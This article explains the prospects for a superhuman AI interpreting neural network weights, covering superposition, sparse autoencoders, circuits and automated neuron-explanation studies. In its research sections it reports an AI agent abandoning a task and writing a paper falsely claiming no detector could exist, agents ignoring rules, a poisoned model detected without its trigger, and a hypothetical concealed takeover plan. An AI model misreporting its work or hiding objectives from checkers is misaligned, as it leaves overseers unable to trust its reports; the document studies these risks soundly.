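# Could a superhuman AI interpret neural network weights far better than human researchers?

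## What does it mean to interpret a network's weights?

An artificial neural network is a program that consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. A training process sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them until the network's outputs score well on some measure, such as how accurately they predict the next word of a text. The finished network may translate, write software or play a game. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

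Interpretability research tries to recover the mechanisms a network learned during training. The motive is partly scientific and partly practical, since people want to inspect AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predict what they will do in untested situations. So far human researchers have explained only fragments of large models. An AI more capable than any person might do far better, but whether it would depends on what "better" means, which in turn depends on what interpreting a network involves.

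### A network small enough to read

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, two middle units and one output unit. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the results. The middle units then replace any negative total with zero, a rule called a ReLU ("rectified linear unit"). The first middle unit has weights 1 for a and −1 for b, and the second has −1 for a and 1 for b. The output unit has weights 1 and 1, so it adds the results from the two middle units.

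Those six weights stay the same whatever the input. The values that the units produce on the way to an answer are the activations, and they change with every input. One run from input to output is a forward pass. Here are three of them:

| a | b | First middle unit | Second middle unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 16 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network computes the gap between its two inputs, regardless of which is larger. A reader can work this out from the six weights without running the network. One middle unit measures how far a exceeds b, the other measures how far b exceeds a, and the output adds the two.

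Even in this example, the weights don't show what the inputs and output stand for. If a is a room's temperature and b is the thermostat setting, the output is how far the room is from the temperature its owner wants. If a and b are bids at an auction, the same six weights compute the gap between the bids. Different weights can also produce the same outputs, for example if the first middle unit's incoming weights are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weight is divided by ten. An interpretation is therefore a statement of what a computation does and what its parts stand for, and even an exact description of the weights is not enough.

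### Why the same exercise fails on a language model

A modern language model has millions of units, called neurons, and trillions of weights, according to a rough count on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Most neurons have no single function. If each did, a computer could catalogue them all, despite their number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

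The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. In the toy network, let a be 1 when a text is in Korean and 0 otherwise, let b do the same for HTTP requests, and suppose that one layer has room for only one number, a − b. A later unit that computes a − b and sets negative results to 0 recovers a, and a unit that does the same with b − a recovers b. The scheme fails only when both properties are present, because the stored number is then 0 and both look absent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this case. If each property occurs independently in 1% of inputs, both appear together in one input in 10,000, and by the paper's formula the scheme recovers about 99% of the variation in each property. A readout that only multiplies and adds, without setting negatives to 0,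 never recovers more than half. Somebody who inspects the stored number will correctly find that it responds to both Korean and HTTP requests.

Networks learn to do this through training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five properties into two numbers. When the properties were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A network with more dimensions has room for many more properties, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

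Even without superposition, a neuron can be ambiguous, firing for more than one kind of context. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four kinds of context, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the prediction error, which training reduces, is about 0.8. If it fires for two kinds and the model has to guess between them, the error is about 0.7. Ordinary language-model training therefore favors the ambiguous neuron.

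In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to interpret one weight at a time, as in the toy network. They set a single weight to zero, collected the words whose prediction changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. Then they tested the rule on fresh text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied brought back at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else brought back at most a quarter. In Pythia-70m, a small, ordinary language model, 0.4% of the sampled weights reliably passed. In a model whose developers had forced about 99% of the weights to zero, 15% of the remaining ones did. Even a passing rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

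Language models are also harder to interpret because their computation is spread out. They move information between words with components called attention heads, which also have mixed roles. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that a single representation can extend over several heads or layers. In the toy network, one could name what each unit in the single middle layer did, but in a language model, a function that one can name may not have a single location.

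### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

If single neurons are the wrong unit, combinations of neurons may be the right one. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. In a three-neuron example from Astral Codex Ten, the activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 while a model processes texts about cats, so the line from the origin to that point may be the "cat" direction. A feature, here, is a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the input or of the computation, though the term has no settled formal definition. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but did not, because a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that chemists have not yet described and have no word for.

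Averaging over texts about cats requires someone to think of cats first, but a sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody named in advance. It is a separate network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers and rebuilds the activations from that list. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises large values in the list, so that only a few entries are active on any one input. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the layer's activation space, and researchers can look up the texts that activate it. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way and argued that the typical feature had a meaning people could understand.

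Later work found problems with the method. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Shi and colleagues cite a more serious result, in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. Autoencoders also split up activations, which are what the network's mechanism works on, not the mechanism itself. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has studied activations at length but paid little attention to how the weights compute them.

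Researchers try to close that gap by looking for circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found a complete one in a model trained on Python code with most of its weights held at zero. It closes a quoted string with the right mark, single or double. In an early layer, one neuron is active on either kind of opening quote, and a second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the place where the string has to end. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and people can read it much as they can read the toy network. The team spent roughly a researcher-day on each circuit it interpreted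 by hand. In ordinary models of equal skill, the smallest circuits for such tasks were about 16 times larger.

Interpretations are less clear for commercial models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". They built a stand-in for the model out of 30 million features and traced which features influenced which. The trace ran from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated the ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence for the Texas step because it comes from the model itself rather than the stand-in. But their tools gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small fraction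 of what the model was doing.

### Who interprets, and who checks

Every case above involves three roles. The subject network is the one under study, the interpreter is the person or AI system that proposes an account of it, and the checker is the person or weaker system that has to decide whether the account is right. Gao and colleagues both interpreted and checked their circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim separated the interpreter from the checker. Google's Gemini 3 Flash interpreted a small transformer (the standard design for language models), and a scoring program with no information about language checked its account.

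The split matters because a fluent account can be wrong. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a language model that inspected image classifiers and named CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as the training data both for networks trained on it and for networks trained on pictures of fast food. Someone who knows the training data can easily catch this error. A scoring program can catch a bad rule about a weight, because a computer can apply the rule to new text. There is no such test for the claim that "this network is trying to please its users." A superhuman interpreter would also be more capable than any human checking its claims. It may have its own use for the answer, since an AI that builds a successor would want to inspect it for much the same reasons that people want to inspect AI systems now.

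### Three different claims

"Far better than humans" can mean at least three things, and they come apart.

Interpreting weights far better than humans can mean doing the same work faster and on more components. Gao and colleagues needed about a day per circuit, and an AI that needed a minute per circuit could cover a whole model. This would be valuable even if each result were no better than a person's.

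Interpreting a network's weights can mean finding structure that people would miss. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve if necessary, but the network had learned to use a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. The case doesn't prove that some structure is beyond people, but it shows the kind of structure a better interpreter might recognise sooner.

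Interpreting a network's weights can also mean identifying a learned objective, which is an outcome that the network's internal computation selects actions to bring about. This outcome may differ from what training rewarded.

Evidence that a system can do one of these is not evidence that it can do the next. A system could label a million neurons as well as a hurried research assistant would and never notice that a network adds numbers using a Fourier transform. It could also notice the Fourier transform and have no idea how to look for an objective, since a network that only adds numbers gives it no practice at that. Current results already show that one ability can appear without another. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) showed raw weights to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and in 12 of 12 trials both named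 the game that a small network plays. On three newly invented games, Astra mostly recovered where things sit on the board, which a person can also see in a simple heatmap of the weights, and mostly missed how the game works. Astra also picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training in 10 of 10 runs, but it never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

Shi and colleagues make similar distinctions between claims about a single feature, using a six-level scale. At the lowest level, a decoder can find the property in the activations, though the network may not use it. Further up, changing the feature changes the network's behaviour through the proposed mechanism. At the highest level, the account predicts what the network will do under changes the account was never fitted to.

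The thermostat network shows why knowing what a unit represents isn't enough to know a network's objective. Suppose a larger network contains those three units and uses them to predict the gap between the room's temperature and the setting after each action it could take. It scores each action by that gap and picks the one with the highest score. If the weight from the gap to the score is −1, the network picks the action that brings the room closest to the setting, whereas a weight of +1 makes it pick the action that takes the room furthest away. An interpreter that had correctly identified the gap unit would still need the sign of that weight to tell which objective the network has.

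## Why expect a superhuman AI to be better at this than people?

The usual argument has four premises:

1. An interpreter can record every weight and every activation of a network exactly.
2. An interpreter can run experiments on a network cheaply and repeat them at will.
3. An AI can work as many copies at once, hold more in view than a person can, and know the whole research literature.
4. Developers can train an AI on interpretability tasks whose answers they already know.

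If "superhuman" means better than every person at every kind of research, then a superhuman AI would by definition be better at interpretability too. But the definition doesn't settle how large the gap would be, or what to expect from systems that are superhuman at some parts of research and poor at others. Those questions depend on whether each of the argument's premises holds.

### Exact records and cheap experiments

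Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that greater access makes artificial networks easier to study than brains. Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons, have limited choice over which ones, and can test only a limited number of stimuli. Researchers studying an artificial network can record, without noise, how every neuron responds to millions of inputs, and can return later to the same, unchanged neurons. They also have all the weights, while neuroscientists still struggle to map which neurons connect to which.

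But human researchers already have this access and still understand only fragments of large models. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compares a network's weights to a program in the form a computer runs, without the source code programmers write and read. Anyone with the file has every instruction but may not know what the program is for. A similar problem arises in neuroscience, where, according to *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the responses of individual neurons are often not enough to explain how a system computes something.

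Experiments that take little compute can help narrow down the possible explanations. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford gives an example in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (January 2026). A neuron in a medical model becomes active for a patient aged 72. It may detect old age or risk factors in general. An interpreter can test this by running the model on a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few, which takes only one forward pass each.

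Some questions take far more time and compute to investigate. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, warn that harder kinds of misbehaviour may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If a learned objective affects behaviour only in such settings, an AI would also need a lot of time and compute to run experiments on it.

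### Copies, memory and the literature

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. If a person spent ten minutes on each, going through them all would take 51,200 hours, or about 26 years at 2,000 working hours a year. A thousand copies of an AI working at the same pace would finish in a little over two days. Chen and colleagues put the cost of their AI agents at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers they hired. At those rates, those 51,200 hours would cost about $7.7 million with people and $205,000 with AI.

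Newer models give human researchers even more to interpret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. One person spending ten minutes on each of the 30 million features would need 2,500 working years.

The argument so far concerns how much work an AI could do. But labeling every neuron in GPT-2 XL wouldn't explain how the neurons work together. The network has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and at ten minutes a pair the thousand copies would need roughly 900 years of continuous work, so somebody has to know which pairs to ignore. The labels may also be inaccurate. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*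 (2023). A later assessment, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found high error rates even among the most confident labels.

There is some evidence that copies and wide reading help with more than labelling. Chen and colleagues had five AI agents at a time look for ways to train misbehaviour out of small language models. The agents read a shared survey of the literature and posted their results to a common forum. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users instead of telling them the truth, the agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with the forum and 17.1% without it. In the test of the survey, they achieved 29.4% with it and 20.7% without it. The team ran each condition only once, so these results are suggestive at best.

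Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, and presumably the same blind spots, so a thousand copies are not equivalent to a thousand researchers. In the same experiment, 98% of the methods that the agents proposed for sycophancy used the same basic approach, which they had taken from the dominant literature.

Memory is the weakest part of the premise, at least for the agents tested in 2026. Chen and colleagues started a fresh session for every attempt and gave the agent a file of notes to carry over. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) let agents work for six days and found that the agents acknowledged explicit rules early on but later ignored them. Both papers the agents wrote exceeded the page limit.

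### Practice with an answer key

Someone who interpreted one circuit every working day, about the pace of Gao and colleagues, would finish around 250 a year. An AI can practise on far more examples and learn immediately whether each answer was right.

Barez describes one way to produce the examples. Developers give the subject network a prompt with a known property, such as an instruction to respond as Harry Potter, and record its activations. They then train a second model to answer questions like "What persona is the model adopting?" from the activations alone. He notes that one such system trained on about a million examples.

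A small experiment by Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger, in *Neurons to Words* (2025), shows the appeal and a limitation of training an AI to interpret networks. They trained an image network to recognise handwritten digits, then generated 15,000 artificial images that contained known shapes. They recorded the activations of the network's first layer for each image and trained a language model to list the shapes from those numbers. But the images contained only seven kinds of shape, such as corners and ellipses, which the researchers had chosen after inspecting the layer by hand, so the language model could not learn to name anything they had not noticed.

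Barez counts this partly as an advantage, since users know which properties the trained model has learned to detect and can trust it on those. The model may still miss anything outside its training. So the premise gives good reason to expect an AI to outperform people at recognising things people can already define. To recognise anything else, the AI has to generalise to cases with no known answer, such as an objective that nobody planted in the network.

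### Who holds the view

OpenAI made a version of this argument in 2023, when it announced the GPT-4 labelling project. It expected explanations to improve as models became more intelligent, and had a little evidence for this. More capable models wrote better explanations on average, although GPT-4's were still worse than people's. OpenAI hoped that models would eventually form and test hypotheses as interpretability researchers do. It also said that some neurons might represent concepts people have no words for.

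Amodei would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, but not because he expects a superhuman AI to do the interpreting. In his essay, AI systems do the labelling, and he wants to automate the search for circuits as well. He sees more intelligent models mostly as a reason to hurry. He describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and considers it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such powerful systems work. A reader who accepted all four premises might ask why those systems couldn't do the interpreting themselves, which Amodei doesn't address in the essay.

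Barez's research agenda gives AI a larger role: an agent would propose hypotheses about a model's internals, find the components responsible, test them and correct the model. Human experts would still judge the explanations. A doctor, for instance, would decide whether the explanation of a diagnosis had exposed a mistake. The agenda is a plan and reports no results.

The claim that a superhuman AI could identify a network's goals by reading its weights is an extrapolation from these three sources, which all make weaker claims.

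### Is labour what the field lacks?

The main objection to the argument is that interpretability needs new concepts and methods, which more labour won't supply. In Amodei's own history of the field, his team turned to language models in 2021 and was held up by superposition until they and others realised that sparse autoencoders could find cleaner units than single neurons. Until then, extra labour would have gone into labelling single neurons, which were the wrong units.

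AI systems may also supply the ideas. Amodei's example of sparse autoencoders gives this some support, because the technique already existed in signal processing, and an AI that knew the literature on both signal processing and interpretability might have made the connection sooner. But it would first have had to work out that superposition was the problem, which it could not have learned by reading about signal processing.

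Two experiments from 2026 offer evidence on whether AI systems can do this kind of work, and the one by Chen and colleagues is the more encouraging. Their agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems.

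The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the people had one attempt each and never saw a score, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct comparison.

They also started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents didn't need a human to choose the direction. They still had human ideas to draw on, because every run began with a survey of published research, nearly all of it presumably by people. When a second AI rejected any proposal it judged too familiar, the winning methods became more novel than the human ideas, by an AI's rating. In a separate audit of the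 trained models' behaviour, the more novel method did much better on one problem and worse on another.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that has no score to measure progress. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent with $3,000 of model usage and six days to work, and had the papers' authors grade the results. Both questions were about the internals of a network. One was whether a language model's personas can be broken into traits and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that uses a model's internals to warn when its predictions from tables of data have become less accurate.

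The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with, but they lacked the judgement to pursue them. The agent working on the detector tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours. With more than a hundred hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agents' AI reviewers also kept rejecting their drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

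Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and had themselves spent far longer than six days on the same questions. Several members of the core team doubt that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and disclose this as a possible bias. A repeat of the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran into much the same problems, so the result isn't specific to one model. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some of them.

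The agents in the main runs of both experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in the underlying model can't explain why one set succeeded and the other failed. The most obvious of several differences between the setups is that Chen and colleagues' agents got a score after every attempt and could see whether they had improved. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Some interpretability work can be scored, such as the rules for single weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested on new text. But Barez points out that the field has no systematic ground truth for most claims about what a network is doing.

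Without a score, nobody may notice that the research has failed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even well-meaning AI systems doing research could produce results that look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor other agents spot. The detector paper got a harsh review because Nguyen had spent months on the same problem. If an AI interpreter tried six ways of finding a dangerous objective in a network, failed each time and reported that there was none, it would be making the same mistake as that paper, and there might be no reviewer who knew the problem well enough to catch it.

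## How well do language models explain single neurons and features?

Labelling neurons is one part of interpretability that a program can score. In a 2023 project, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL and devised a way to score the labels, most of which scored poorly. This result strengthened the belief that people can rarely understand single neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the project, argued that he and the rest of the field had misread the evidence and that most neurons are understandable.

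### How the score works

The team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads), and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), they then showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron, along with the activations. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A second run of GPT-4, the simulator, received the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token.

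The explanation score is the correlation between the real activations, a, and the simulated ones, s:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

The barred letters are averages over all the tokens. Suppose the text is "The lemon tart was sour" and GPT-4's explanation of a neuron is "citrus fruit". With invented activations, the calculation looks like this:

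| Token | Real | Simulated | Real minus average (3) | Simulated minus average (2) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| lemon | 8 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| tart | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| was | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| sour | 5 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |

The products add up to 50. The squared differences from the average add up to 48 for the real values and 80 for the simulated ones, so the score is 50 divided by the square root of 48 × 80, or about 0.81. A score of 1 means the simulated values rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and 0 means they are unrelated. Squaring the score gives the share of the variation that the explanation accounts for, here about 65%.

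"Citrus fruit" does well even though it misses "sour", the token with the second-highest activation. A better explanation, "sour tastes", might lead the simulator to predict 0, 8, 4, 0 and 8, which would score 0.94.

Most neurons are rarely active, so a random excerpt often contains no activity to predict. The team therefore tested each explanation on ten excerpts, five with high activations and five chosen at random.

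They also had a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the network runs, and measures how much the network's next-token predictions shift. The score is 1 minus the ratio of that shift to the shift caused by holding the neuron at its average value. An explanation scores 1 if the predictions stay the same, and 0 if the simulated activations shift them as much as the average value does. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. GPT-4 might have been passing information to the simulator in wording that made no sense to people, so the team also checked that people preferred the high-scoring explanations, and found that they did.

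### The results in 2023

Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, got an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI considered most of these neurons not very interesting, and said that GPT-4 had failed to understand many of the interesting neurons. The average score was only 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data. Scores were lower in later layers and when the network being explained was larger. Many explanations named a general category when the neuron responded to something narrower.

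Scores rose only slowly as the explainers became more capable. Contractors hired by OpenAI to write explanations outscored GPT-4, but their scores were also low.

A low score can have several causes, and we can't tell from the score alone which one applies. GPT-4 may have written a bad explanation, or the simulator may have misapplied a good one, since even the best simulators predicted activations less accurately than people did. The neuron might also respond to several unrelated things, or to something people have no words for, and then no short explanation would score well.

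Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them, so at least some of the first explanations could have been better. Scores rose much more when the team replaced single neurons with directions in the activation space of one layer. They started with random directions, had GPT-4 explain each, and adjusted the direction until its activations more closely matched those simulated from the explanation. The average score in that layer was 0.147 for neurons and 0.718 for the adjusted directions. Higher scores were to be expected because the procedure chose directions to fit their explanations, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that neurons are the wrong unit.

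### Cheaper scores and trained explainers

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute when a sparse autoencoder produces millions of features. In 2024, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, introduced detection scoring, which takes less compute because it needs only one prediction per text. A model is given an explanation and a batch of texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. The score depends on how many texts it classifies correctly. If five of ten texts activate a citrus feature, and the model picks four of those and one other, it has classified eight correctly, whereas guessing would get about five. Detection scoring doesn't test whether the explanation predicts how strongly the feature activates or on which word.

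*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied a similar yes-or-no test to 300 of GPT-4's top-scoring explanations from 2023. On average, 64% of the strings that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. Even a high score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is accurate.

SASC, a method developed mainly at Microsoft Research, tests an explanation of a component on new text. A language model writes passages that fit the explanation, and the score measures how much more they activate the component than unrelated passages do. Its developers also tried SASC on artificial components, each built to respond to a known theme. It identified 88% of the themes, and about 67% when the researchers added noise or restricted the texts it could learn from. Atkinson and Feucht suspect these figures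 are somewhat inflated, because SASC learned from the same dataset that supplied the themes.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trained a model specifically to explain neurons. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used it to describe every neuron in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The explainer has only 8 billion weights, so it takes little compute to run. Choi and colleagues report that its descriptions are about as good as a human expert's when graded by a program.

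SASC's explanations of features in BERT, an older language model, also scored higher than people's, again on an automated measure. Together with the 2023 result, this suggests that AI caught up with people at writing explanations that score well. But each comparison used a different network and different human explanations, and none shows that a description is correct.

Different models can also explain the same neuron quite differently. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of neurons and features, lists two explanations for one neuron in GPT-2 Small. One, generated by GPT-4 Turbo, is that the neuron responds to names of people and places. The other, generated by GPT-5, is that it responds to mentions of a particular basketball player and to runs of repeated numerals. Neither has a score that would show whether the newer model's explanation is better.

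### Cammarata's case for single neurons

The best-known example of a polysemantic neuron is one in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, considers whether the neuron might detect something that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, in which case it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. The explainer reports that researchers ran experiments of this kind and found that the neuron responded only to cats and cars.

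Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", an essay he published on 15 October 2026. When he looked at the images again for a single common feature, he saw a V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell or the face of a dobermann. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. He has found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by different kinds of object, and he knows of nobody who had noticed them before.

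Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first detects one pattern and then others that build on it. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the first and last would conclude that the neuron mixed unrelated things. Superposition also predicts mixed neurons, but with unrelated meanings. Cammarata helped propose both explanations, and now thinks the field was wrong to bet on superposition.

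Another of Cammarata's examples, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything* on the blog thezvi, shows why AI tools might help. Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and the Bengali turned out to be related to "pr" as well. Few people can read both Bengali and Base64, but a language model may be able to read both without being told to look for them.

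Cammarata also gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a large open model from Alibaba. The audit treats the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, that 7% have two related functions, and that he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. Counting poles makes neurons look simpler, because a neuron with a different meaning at each end counts as two poles with one meaning each. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights and has promised the details in a companion paper.

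Cammarata compares explaining a network to solving a crossword, in which every answer narrows down the ones that cross it. If he is right, explaining a whole network may be easier than finding one part of it, such as whatever produces deception. He also thinks that neurons in larger networks respond to narrower concepts, which makes them easier to recognise. He suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms this way might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls this idea highly speculative.

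In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits directly through neurons. This removes one reason to prefer autoencoders, but people may still be unable to say what the neurons in a circuit mean, even when there are only a few.

### From 1.7% to 70%

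The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning. The sample is large enough that chance alone would move this figure by only about four percentage points either way. The newspaper compares the 70% with the 1.7% he had managed to interpret in 2023, but the two percentages measure different things.

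The 1.7% from 2023 is the share of neurons (5,203 of 307,200) for which GPT-4's explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in activations. The 70% rests on a judgement about whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron can easily have one main meaning and still fall short of the 2023 standard. Suppose the "iy" neuron reads "diy means do it yourself" and has an activation of 8 on "diy", 8 on "yourself" and 0 on the other three tokens. A simulator given only the explanation that the neuron detects "iy" would predict a high value for "diy" and 0 for the rest. The score would be 0.61, which accounts for only 37.5% of the variation. The neuron would not count as explained by the 2023 standard, but Cammarata might well count it as having one main meaning and an offshoot.

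So some of the gain comes from a looser standard. Since GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2019, the rest must come from better AI tools, Cammarata's new way of looking at neurons, or both. The two percentages don't show how much each contributed. Scoring his new explanations with the 2023 simulator would separate the effects of the looser standard and better explanations. Giving the same AI tools to somebody who had never read the essay would help show how much depended on him.

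The cat-and-car neuron suggests that Cammarata's own contribution matters. He had studied InceptionV1 for thousands of hours, and says he saw the V shape in about five seconds once he thought to ask what the images had in common. An AI could have asked that question about every neuron, but a person came up with it.

The question also carries a risk, since a determined interpreter can find something in common between almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay about Cammarata's work, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The example is meant to show how a jumble can turn out to make sense, but a clever enough interpreter could produce an equally neat answer for a random list. The V shape is convincing because it also predicts which other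 images will activate the neuron and which will not. The 70% figure matters less than whether the explanation for each of the 350 or so neurons behind it would pass a test like that.

### The replies

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Mowshowitz, who surveyed the reactions on thezvi, thinks the work is solid but overstated in places, and warns against reading the figures as a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%. That comparison is worse than the one with 70%, because the 90% comes from a different network and counts poles.

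Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several neurons in the essay still look polysemantic.

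Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects, but that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The labels for both neurons would be correct but would give no hint of the plan. This objection would apply even if all of Cammarata's percentages were right.

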